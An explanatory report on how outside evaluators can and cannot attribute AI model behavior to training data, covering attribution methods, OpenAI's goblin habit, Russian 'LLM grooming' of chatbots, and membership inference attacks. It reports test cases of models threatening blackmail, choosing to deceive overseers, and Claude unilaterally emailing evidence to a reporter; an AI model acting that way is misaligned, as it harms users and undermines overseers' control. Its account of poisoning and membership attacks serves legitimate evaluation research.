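# What outside evaluators can infer about the training data causes of AI model behavior

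## What it means to say that training data caused a behavior

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it by running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Most of a model's habits come from this process, not from rules a programmer wrote. So when a model threatens blackmail in a test or favors one side in politics, people tend to look for the cause in the training text. Many of those who make claims about these causes are outside evaluators, people who test a model without the developer's private data, logs or training code. What they can establish depends on what they are claiming and how much of the model they can see.

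### How a model gets its training data

A corpus is the body of text that a developer trains a model on. Most developers keep theirs secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything behind its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. About 76% of the tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and discarded most of them as spam, adult content, foreign-language text or duplicates. It also repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times.

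Midtraining comes next, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen text. For Olmo 3, it used 100 billion tokens and introduced examples of following instructions, as well as reasoning written out by other AI models. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample conversations. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the training program rewards the good ones. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), post-training for Olmo 3 used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total. Post-training directly affects how the assistant answers people, so its small share of the tokens is a poor guide to its effect. A claim about "the training data" could refer to any of these stages.

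### What an evaluator can see

| Access | What the evaluator has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts in, text out, nothing more | Claude |
| Grey-box | Also the probability the model gives to each token | Some GPT models |
| Weights | The model's parameters, to download and run | Qwen 3 |
| Weights with data | The parameters and the corpus | Olmo 3 |
| Developer's records | Training code, logs, internal test results | The developer's own staff |

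*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) draws the same line between black-box and grey-box access. Grey-box access to commercial models has become rarer. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude never returned token probabilities and that Gemini stopped at version 3.1 Pro, so GPT is the only one of the three families that still does.

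Terms for kinds of access vary between papers, which can easily mislead readers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for a company that deploys someone else's model and holds its own prompts and logs. Such a company may know a lot about an incident but nothing about the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts access to training data, documentation and internal evaluation findings in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

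Even with a model's weights, an evaluator can't work out what would have happened without some training text unless they know what else was in the corpus. The weights let the evaluator run the model freely, inspect its internal calculations and train it further, but they don't come with a list of what the developer trained on.

### The claim as a comparison

To say that a set of text S caused a behavior b is to compare the model that exists with models that a developer could have trained on the same data D minus S:

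**effect of S on b = (average of b over models trained on D) − (average of b over models trained on D without S)**

Suppose S is a set of training documents and b is the share of test runs in which a model threatens blackmail. If b averages 40% across models trained with S and 5% across models retrained without it, S has an effect of 35 percentage points. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) call this quantity "mean influence" in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same comparison and explicitly requires that the retraining follow the same procedure. Otherwise, the effect of a change in model size or learning rate could be mistaken for an effect of the data.

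The formula uses averages because training is partly random. The starting parameters and the order of the text both depend on a random seed, so two training runs on identical data give two different models. If one model trained with S threatens blackmail in 42% of test runs and one trained without it does so in 37%, the gap may be due to chance. However, an average can hide how much models vary between seeds. Suppose every seed gives a model with a 40% rate when S is included, while without S half the seeds give 80% and half give 0%. The formula gives an effect of zero, yet S matters a great deal to anyone using one particular model, because it changes the rate by 40 percentage points for every seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a mild version of this in a toy regression task, where removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between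 retrained models.

Measuring the effect directly requires training many models. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), estimating a single example's effect to within an error of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² models, so halving the error takes four times as many. For each of 50 seeds, the validation experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing. That came to 2,550 training runs for a corpus of only 1,024 short sequences. By contrast, a single 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model occupied 1,024 processors for about 56 days, at a cost Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million.

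The measured behavior, b, is always narrower than the word used for it in a headline. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI makes models misbehave, using 4,174 written scenarios that each offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving an overseer. Here b is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight prompt formats. Choosing to deceive in a written scenario is some evidence of how a model would act with real tools, but it is not the same as acting that way. The result also depends on the stage of training at which b is measured. Adding invented documents about misaligned AI raised the pretrained model's rate from 45% to 51%, but after identical post-training, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one without them.

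The text S can be one document, a source such as Reddit, a theme, or a whole training stage. People usually mean a theme, which is the hardest of these to delimit. In one comparison, Tice and colleagues removed a theme using a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. But the list covered AI discussion in general as well as fiction about hostile machines, so the 14-point drop can't be attributed to removing stories about evil AI specifically.

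The effect of removing S also depends on what replaces it. If a developer deletes S and adds nothing, the model trains on less text, which alone may change its behavior. Tice and colleagues filled the gap by repeating documents from the rest of the corpus, so their 14-point difference compares training on AI discussion with training on more ordinary web text. Replacing S with stories about well-behaved AI would be a different experiment and would probably show a larger effect, because adding such stories to the unfiltered data lowered the rate to 9%.

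"Without S" is ambiguous in another way when S has been published, because it can mean either that the developer removed S from the training data or that S never existed. Removing the script of a famous film about a murderous computer leaves in the data reviews, jokes and forum arguments that would not exist if nobody had made the film. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem for tests of whether a text was in the data, and it applies just as much to claims about cause.

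Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say what caused a behavior, because the model produces part of its later training data. Removing a document from pretraining changes the answers the model writes months later, and therefore the rewards it receives. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two questions: what happens if the altered model trains on the original later data, and what happens if it generates new data itself. Rege proves that answering the first question does not in general answer the second, and constructs a small example in which the two effects have opposite signs. A claim about a deployed assistant seems more naturally read as an answer to the second question, which is also harder to test.

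### When either of two sources is enough

Suppose a corpus contains a collection of science fiction stories and an archive of forum posts that speculate about AI, either of which could teach a model to blackmail.

| Training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Stories and forum posts | 40% |
| Forum posts only | 40% |
| Stories only | 40% |
| Neither | 5% |

Removing only the stories leaves the blackmail rate at 40%, so their effect is 0. Removing only the forum posts also has an effect of 0, but removing both lowers the rate by 35 points. Each zero is a correct measure of what one source adds when the other is still there, but it would be a mistake to add the zeros and conclude that the text had nothing to do with the blackmail.

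Testing one document at a time makes this problem worse. If each of the two sources holds 10,000 documents, deleting any one leaves 19,999 others that train the same behavior. Every document therefore scores zero, and an evaluator who trusted the scores would conclude that neither source caused the behavior, even though the two produce it together.

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance*, prove this for a simplified model in which training examples fall into groups and any one member has the same effect as its whole group. If a group has at least two members, removing one example at a time gives each of them a value of exactly zero. They contrast this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the examples in every possible order and averages how much each contributes when it is added. In the table above, the stories contribute 35 points if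 they are added first and nothing if they are added second, so the stories and the forum posts each get 17.5 points. This is a reasonable way to divide blame, but it does not predict the effect of deleting the stories, which is still zero.

Real language models do show redundancy, although Bai and Zhi do not claim that real data fits their model exactly. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some of these remained in the corpus as near-copies or short overlapping fragments, and others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When the researchers used a looser filter that also removed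 partial matches, only about 1% could still be completed. Both tests measured the same behavior and differed only in which text counted as part of S.

The reverse can also happen if a model needs both the stories and the forum posts to learn blackmail. Removing either source then lowers the blackmail rate from 40% to 5%, an effect of 35 points. The two effects add up to 70 points, twice the increase that the sources produce together. Because of both patterns, the question "what share of the behavior comes from this source?" often has no single answer. It is more useful for an evaluator to specify which text is removed and what remains in the corpus.

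### Presence, capacity and responsibility

"The model does this because of its training data" usually bundles together three claims, which need different evidence.

- **Presence claim:** the developer trained the model on this text.
- **Capacity claim:** text of this kind can produce the behavior in a comparable model.
- **Responsibility claim:** this model would behave differently if its developer had left the text out.

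If the training corpus is public, anyone can check whether it contains a text by searching for the text and its near-copies. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts a near-duplicate as part of the training data because the model has had the content either way. For a closed model, the evaluator needs membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data. The test needs a known false positive rate, which is how often it indicates that a text was in the data when it was not. Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot put a limit on this rate for ordinary text in a closed model, because that would require training the same model without the text.

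Showing capacity, meaning that a kind of training data can cause a behavior, requires an experiment, but the experiment can use a different model. Tice and colleagues provide such evidence from models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their evidence from filtering is stronger than their evidence from adding documents about misaligned AI. Filtering also lowered the rate of misaligned answers on a second set of questions, from 40% to 22%, while the added documents left that rate at 40%. The error bars cover variation between prompts but not between random seeds, because no training run was repeated.

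Responsibility is the hardest to show. It requires making the comparison in the formula for the actual model, with the developer's corpus, procedure and budget. Outsiders substitute less demanding methods, such as influence functions, which use a finished model to estimate how an output would shift if one training example counted for slightly more or less. *MAGIC* (2025) also points out that attribution methods usually predict the average behavior of newly trained models, while people often want to know about one specific model. If changing only the random seed moves the blackmail rate between 30% and 50%, an average effect of 35 points very likely holds for the model at hand, but an average effect of 5 points may not.

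Training data can be in the corpus and be capable of producing a behavior without being responsible for it. In the invented example, the stories are in the corpus and can produce blackmail by themselves, but the model would behave the same without them. Courts make a similar distinction in chemical-injury cases, where a plaintiff must show both that a substance can cause the disease and that it caused this particular illness.

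### Why presence alone proves little

Presence is the claim of the three that outsiders most often try to establish, and for web text it is the least informative. Ettinger and colleagues write that their pretraining mix consists largely of the same types of sources as other open recipes. Closed developers do not publish their mixes, but they very likely use the public web too. A well-known story about a murderous computer is probably in nearly every large corpus, in many copies, so an evaluator learns almost nothing by showing that a particular corpus contains it.

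A text that every developer trained on cannot explain why their models behave differently. Suppose ten developers all trained on the story and three of their models blackmail. The story may still be necessary for the blackmail, but something else has to explain why only three models do it. It could be how often each developer repeated such text, what it added in midtraining, or how it post-trained the model. Evaluators can't learn about any of these just from finding the story in the training data.

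Knowing that a text was in the training data tells an evaluator more when the text is unusual, such as a document that only one developer had. Knowing that a text was absent would be even more useful, because a model cannot have learned from text that was never in its corpus, even in near-copies. But absence is hard to show from outside. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* explains that failing to extract a passage from a model is no evidence that the passage was missing from the data, because models do not memorize everything they train on.

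## Stating the claim and ruling out causes other than the suspected data

Before looking for a text in a model's training data, an outside evaluator needs to check whether the behavior comes from training. A chatbot's answer also depends on hidden instructions, web pages it retrieves and the wording of the question. Checking these takes far less work than testing the training data. The check works best if the evaluator starts with a claim that a result could contradict.

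### Writing a claim that could be false

"Chatbots repeat Russian propaganda because Russia flooded their training data" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which text, which model or how much repetition would count. A testable version might be "With web search off, this model affirms these 20 false stories from Russian sites in at least 15% of its answers, and 20 similar stories that those sites never published in less than 5%." That claim would be wrong if both rates were 5%.

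The second group of stories is there because a raw frequency means little by itself. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of chatbots' repetitive phrasing, recommends asking whether a word is more common in a chatbot's output than in a matched sample of the same genre. For example, it's normal for a chatbot to mention goblins often while helping someone write a fantasy novel.

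The evaluator should also record the version and the date, since a developer can change a model without renaming it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that users complained of excessive flattery after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Tests run a few weeks apart under that name could have measured different models.

Single answers are unreliable too. For its brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked the model Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Some answers reported no evidence of the capture, and others stated it as fact.

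### Six other explanations

| Rival cause | An outsider's check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Change it or remove it | The developer may add instructions that nobody outside can see |
| Live web search | Ask the same questions with search on and off | Citations may not list every page the model read |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | Compare an open model before and after this step | A closed model offers no direct check |
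| Fine-tuning examples | Search published examples; compare base and post-trained versions | Most developers keep their examples secret |
| Text written by other models | Look for the same habit in older models | Both models may have learned it from the web |
| Cues in the test | Reword the question or edit the scenario | One edit may change several things at once |

A system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of the user's conversation, can produce a behavior or hide one. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes a file OpenAI posted publicly for Codex, its coding agent, that tells the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons. Anyone who tested Codex as shipped would have underestimated the underlying model's tendency to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes a command that starts Codex without those instructions,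 which makes their effect easy to check.

Asking about a recent event is often as useful as turning web search off for telling whether an answer came from search or training. A model can't have learned in pretraining about something that happened after its developer collected the data, so an answer about last week's rumor must draw on search or on the question itself. Links at the end of an answer are weaker evidence, since GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, only one of which left citations. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) applies a more careful check to 100 claims, comparing what an answer asserts with its cited pages. Anything the pages don't support came from somewhere else, possibly training, though it could also be a guess.

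Outside evaluators can best check whether the reward or the fine-tuning examples caused a behavior when the model is open. Many developers release both the base model, which has only been through pretraining, and the finished assistant. If the base model shows the behavior in 3% of runs and the assistant in 30%, something in post-training is probably necessary for it. With Olmo 3, an evaluator can also compare the versions saved after each post-training step. But a base model continues text instead of answering questions, so the two versions need different prompts, which may account for part of the gap. Post-training may also bring out something the model learned in pretraining, in which case both stages are causes.

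Outsiders can also make fine-tuning examples of the suspected kind. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) took 10,000 user prompts from a public dataset, had the small open model Qwen3-4B answer them under an instruction to always include a goblin, and kept only the answers that did. Training another model on such a set can support a capacity claim about goblins, but it can't show that OpenAI's examples looked like this. The set also illustrates the fifth rival, because a model trained on it may also pick up Qwen's other habits. An evaluator who suspects this kind of copying can test whether the older model has the same habit at a similar rate.

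Cues in a test can change the result a great deal. The Insider reports a study in which chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to openly manipulative ones. A subtler problem in tests where a model acts as an agent is that it may treat the scenario as a story. *Claude Finds God*, a magazine interview with the Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Fish, discusses a test in which Claude managed an inbox where every email spelled out terrible wrongdoing. Claude gathered the evidence and sent it to an invented address, "investigative.reporter@protonmail.net". Bowman regarded this as a sign that the model was playing along with a story. To check whether this affects the result, an evaluator can rewrite the emails to look like a real inbox and run the test again.

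### What editing the prompt can show

Evaluators can now automate this kind of editing. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) presents CHIVE, a pipeline from Anthropic and its fellows program. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a second AI model flags anything unexpected. An AI investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behavior. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures the change in how often the behavior occurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. An investigation costs one or two dollars.

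In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining the function randomNum(max, min). Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed max and min to "a" and "b".

The names therefore cause the error, in the sense that it almost disappears without them. But the model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so the experiment can't explain why Gemma relies so heavily on names. Perhaps it trained on a lot of code in which "max" and "min" mean what they normally mean. Testing that would require changing the training data. Karvonen and colleagues say in a footnote that their explanations do not concern the training data that produced a behavior.

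In another of their cases, a model converting code to MATLAB, a programming language popular with engineers, replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same in other MATLAB prompts but never in R or JavaScript. The experiments establish only that asking for MATLAB triggers the substitution. An evaluator could easily go beyond this and report MATLAB tutorials as the cause, because the tutorials very likely do contain a lot of sine waves.

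Editing a prompt shows how one model's behavior differs between two prompts, while a claim about training data concerns how differently trained models behave on the same prompt. The prompt and the training data can both contribute to a behavior, so finding the line in a scenario that triggers blackmail doesn't rule out the training data as a cause. The edit is stronger evidence against one developer's unusual data as the cause when the deleted line was close to an instruction to behave that way and other developers' models respond to it in the same way, because such data would then explain little of the behavior.

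It is also hard to get from a trigger to a cause by looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, then asked it to predict which prompt edits would change the behavior. The agent did no better than one that had only read the conversation.

### Why two releases are not an experiment

When a new release behaves differently from the last one, people often attribute the change to new training data. When two copies of Claude 4 talked to each other at length, they tended to move from philosophy to gratitude to something like religious bliss, with spiral emojis. An interviewer asked Bowman and Fish what had changed since Claude 3.7. Bowman answered that differences between Claude models are "so far from being controlled experiments" that comparing the models reveals little about where the behavior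 came from. The models differ in their pretraining methods and data, in how Anthropic fine-tuned them, and in how much weight it gave each part of the fine-tuning. Any of these differences could have caused the behavior, and outsiders can't observe them.

It was also uncertain when the behavior began. Kyle Fish pointed out that earlier Anthropic models did this too, to varying degrees, and that the team had only started running such conversations while studying the newest ones, so the behavior looked new partly because the test was new.

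Older model releases are more useful for ruling causes out than for confirming them. Suppose an evaluator blames a novel published in 2025 for a model's threats. If a model released in 2024 makes the same threats at the same rate, the novel can't have started them.

### OpenAI's goblins

In April 2026, OpenAI published an explanation of why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions came disproportionately from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

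A user could have found this clustering by running a few thousand identical prompts under each personality and counting mentions of goblins. The exact figures come from OpenAI's traffic, so a user couldn't have found those. The same test would have shown that goblins also appeared without the Nerdy setting, but less often. The part of the Nerdy system prompt that OpenAI has published asks for playful language and doesn't mention goblins.

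This would have been a real discovery, but it would not have identified the cause. OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. That counts against a general rise in the popularity of goblins in web text, but pretraining could produce the same clustering if the model had learned from the web that playful, nerdy people talk about goblins. Someone had to look at the reward to decide between these explanations.

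One of the rewards OpenAI used in reinforcement learning was a score meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared the scores of outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of outputs for the same task that didn't. The outputs with the creatures scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, though this figure doesn't show how much higher. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

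The habit probably spread further because OpenAI reuses text that its models write:

1. The reward favors a playful answer, which happens to contain a goblin.
2. The model writes more answers with goblins.
3. Some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. A model that trains on the examples mentions goblins even more readily.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The reward, the fine-tuning examples and the model-written text are all parts of one feedback loop, so an evaluator would be wrong to insist on one of them as the cause.

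The system prompt mattered as well. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 never had that personality, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause.

Outsiders could not have reached this explanation, because the reward scores, the outputs from training and the fine-tuning examples are all private. They might well have blamed fantasy novels, since a cause that doesn't resemble the behavior is hard to guess. Even OpenAI's evidence lacks the comparison that a responsibility claim requires. The company removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its data, but it doesn't report training two models that differed only in the reward. Its account is still convincing, because the reward audit and the tracking during training both support the same explanation.

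### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have very few readers, and one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month. Researchers therefore suspect that the network is publishing for AI models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

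The best-known evidence is *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it used a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the claim, including some that also urged caution. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

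Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) is typical of press coverage of NewsGuard's report. The report refers to both training data and "retrieved data", but its examples suggest the chatbots found the articles through search. To support a false story about Ukrainian soldiers, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before the report came out. An article that recent was almost certainly not in the pretraining data of a chatbot already in use.

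*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, repeated the exercise in April 2025 and found a much lower figure. The researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the network, usually while disputing the story. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. General questions about well-covered topics produced none.

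Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds mostly the sites that invented the story. This explains the citations well, since the links come from search, but it is a weaker argument against grooming. They reason that grooming would make the network turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. But a model might also rely on propaganda from its training mainly where it had little else to learn from, so both theories predict trouble with obscure topics. The audit couldn't distinguish between them because it didn't control whether each chatbot searched.

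Gemini's results don't fully fit either theory. It never cited the network, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Those answers may have drawn on other websites or on training data, or simply followed the premise of the question.

Later tests produced an even wider range of figures. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes an automated audit with nearly 90,000 responses. GDI deliberately asked about data voids.

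| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, three wordings each | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent false claims, two wordings each | About 25% failed to debunk it fully |
| GDI, 2026 | Stories with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a caveat |
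| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000 questions about Ukraine | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

These figures are compatible, because they mostly reflect which questions the researchers chose and what they counted as repetition. They also depend on timing. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that once fact-checkers have debunked a story, chatbots begin to cite them. Five of the questions in the April audit came from NewsGuard's widely reported test the month before.

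NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) provides some direct evidence about search. It found that chatbots repeated false news claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links both changes to the spread of live web search. Part of the rise comes from chatbots answering more questions, since the rate excluding refusals rose only from 26% to 35%. The companies also changed their models in that year, so this evidence has the same weakness as any comparison of releases.

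GDI came closer to an experiment by blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. Those sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 against 13), perhaps because other pages carried the same stories, though there were too few answers to detect a modest effect.

The strongest evidence about training comes from the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reported that the Common Crawl web archive held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl could therefore have supplied almost no Pravda text to the models that NewsGuard tested in March 2025, although developers also collect pages themselves. Later models could have trained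 on far more of it, unless their developers filtered it out, as TildeOpen's did (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

DFRLab also tested what the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had memorized. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab tested other propaganda instead. Given the opening of a January 2023 article about Ukrainian laboratories from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this to mean that pages in Common Crawl aren't necessarily in the training data, which is true, but the model's failure to reproduce Doppelgänger's pages doesn't show that they were absent. The RT result is good evidence that the article was in the training data,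 but it doesn't establish that a chatbot built on Llama would repeat the story when someone asks about it, let alone that Pravda played any part.

To separate the effects of training from those of search, an evaluator could turn search off and ask a model about false stories that the Pravda network published well before the model's training data ended. The evaluator would also ask about invented stories that nobody has published, to measure how often the model agrees with any suggestion. If the model agreed with the published stories more often, that would suggest it had learned them in training. NPR cites a study in *Nature* that found models more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English, so state media can apparently have this kind of influence. But the Pravda network copies nearly everything it publishes, so the model could have learned the same stories from RT. To trace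 them to Pravda, the evaluator would need wording that appears only on the network's own pages.

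## Testing whether a given text was in the training data

After ruling out the system prompt, live search and the other possible causes, an evaluator next needs to find out whether the suspected text was in the training data. For a closed model, outsiders have to work from how the model responds to the text. Membership inference uses statistical analysis of these responses to infer whether the text is a "member", meaning that the model trained on it, or a "non-member". A more demanding method is to get the model to reproduce the text word for word.

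### How membership inference works

Training adjusts a model to predict its training text, so the model usually predicts that text slightly better than similar text it hasn't trained on. An evaluator with grey-box access can measure this by running the text through the model and recording the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The simplest score is the loss:

**loss = −(average of the natural logarithms of the token probabilities)**

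Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 10%, 80% and 20%. The loss is 1.21. If the model had trained on the text, the probabilities might be 60%, 20%, 90% and 40%, for a loss of 0.79. The evaluator chooses a threshold, say 1.0, and treats any text with a lower loss as part of the training data.

Researchers measure how well a threshold works by trying it on texts they know to be members (in the training data) or non-members. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags. A stricter threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes the test's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

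Even when a test's true and false positive rates are accurate, the chance that a flagged text was in the training data depends on how common members are among the texts the evaluator checks. Suppose a test flags 42% of members and 5% of non-members. If half of the texts are members, about 89% of the flagged texts were in the training data. If only one text in twenty is a member, about 31% of the flagged texts were.

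A low loss can also mean that a text is easy to predict. A list of US states will probably have a low loss whether or not the model trained on that particular copy. Min-K%, a popular variant, therefore averages the loss over only the least likely tokens in a text. Another variant accounts for how far the text can be compressed, since repetitive text is easy to compress.

The strongest methods use reference models, which researchers train themselves on similar data. In the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, each reference model trains on a random half of a large collection, so any given text is in the training data of about half the models. (Privacy researchers developed these tests, which is why they call them attacks.) For each text, the researchers then have one set of losses from models that trained on it and another from models that didn't:

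**LiRA score = (likelihood of the observed loss if the model trained on the text) ÷ (likelihood of that loss if it didn't)**

The list of states would have a low loss in both sets, so its score would be close to 1 and the test wouldn't flag it.

### Estimating the score from text alone

Claude returns no token probabilities, so an outsider can't calculate the loss directly. Niu and colleagues estimate it by sampling instead. Their method, WPMIA, has four steps:

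1. Give the model the opening of the text and ask for the next word only. Do this ten times.
2. Count how often the answer matches the real next word, with partial credit for words of similar meaning.
3. Take the logarithm of this estimated probability, move on to the next word, and average the results over the whole text.
4. Repeat the process with seven known non-members placed in front of the text, and again with seven known members.

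WPMIA gives partial credit to words with similar meanings because it uses only ten samples. A word that the model gives a 3% chance will usually not appear in ten samples, so without partial credit its estimated probability would be zero. WPMIA scores how close two words are in meaning, with identical words scoring 1, and counts a word that scores 0.8 as about 0.14 of a match.

Step 4 relies on a finding from earlier research that putting unfamiliar text first tends to make members harder to predict and affects non-members less. The final score is the difference between the two averages from step 4, divided by the average without any added text. Most of the method's performance comes from the added text. On the open model Pythia-6.9B, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62 without it and about 0.85 with it.

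However, the evaluator must already know that some texts were in the training data, which is hard to establish for a closed model. When Niu and colleagues deliberately mislabeled six of the fourteen added texts, the AUC fell to 0.49. Artificial substitutes gave a higher AUC of 0.75.

They then tried the method on three commercial models, using 120 members and 120 non-members from a benchmark called WikiMIA-25:

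| Model | AUC | Members flagged at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.91 | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78 | 36.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.66 | 22.1% |
| Average | 0.79 | 42.0% |

Testing each model took about 240,000 requests and cost between $78 and $267, which many outside evaluators could afford. The sample is small, since 5% of 120 non-members is only six texts. The main weakness is that the 5% rate may not apply to the text an evaluator wants to test, and a larger sample would not fix this.

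### Why outsiders can't bound the false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues point out that the false positive rate for a particular text x is a fact about models that nobody has trained:

**false positive rate for x = share of models trained without x that the test would still flag**

Outsiders can't train a comparison model without the text in question, so they usually run the test on other texts that the existing model can't have trained on. This measures how the test performs on those texts, rather than how it would perform on the text in question if the model hadn't trained on it.

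Zhang and colleagues show the difference with an example of a "bad" model. Suppose half of all models trained without x would give x a low loss by chance, while all of them would give every other non-member a high loss. An evaluator who checks the test on those other texts will find a false positive rate of 0%, but the true rate for x is 50%.

The comparison texts also need to resemble x. Outsiders often use text published after the developer finished collecting data, because the model can't have trained on it. But newer text mentions people and events that weren't in the training data, so the model's loss on it may be higher for that reason alone. An older text would then look like training data by comparison, even if the developer had never used it.

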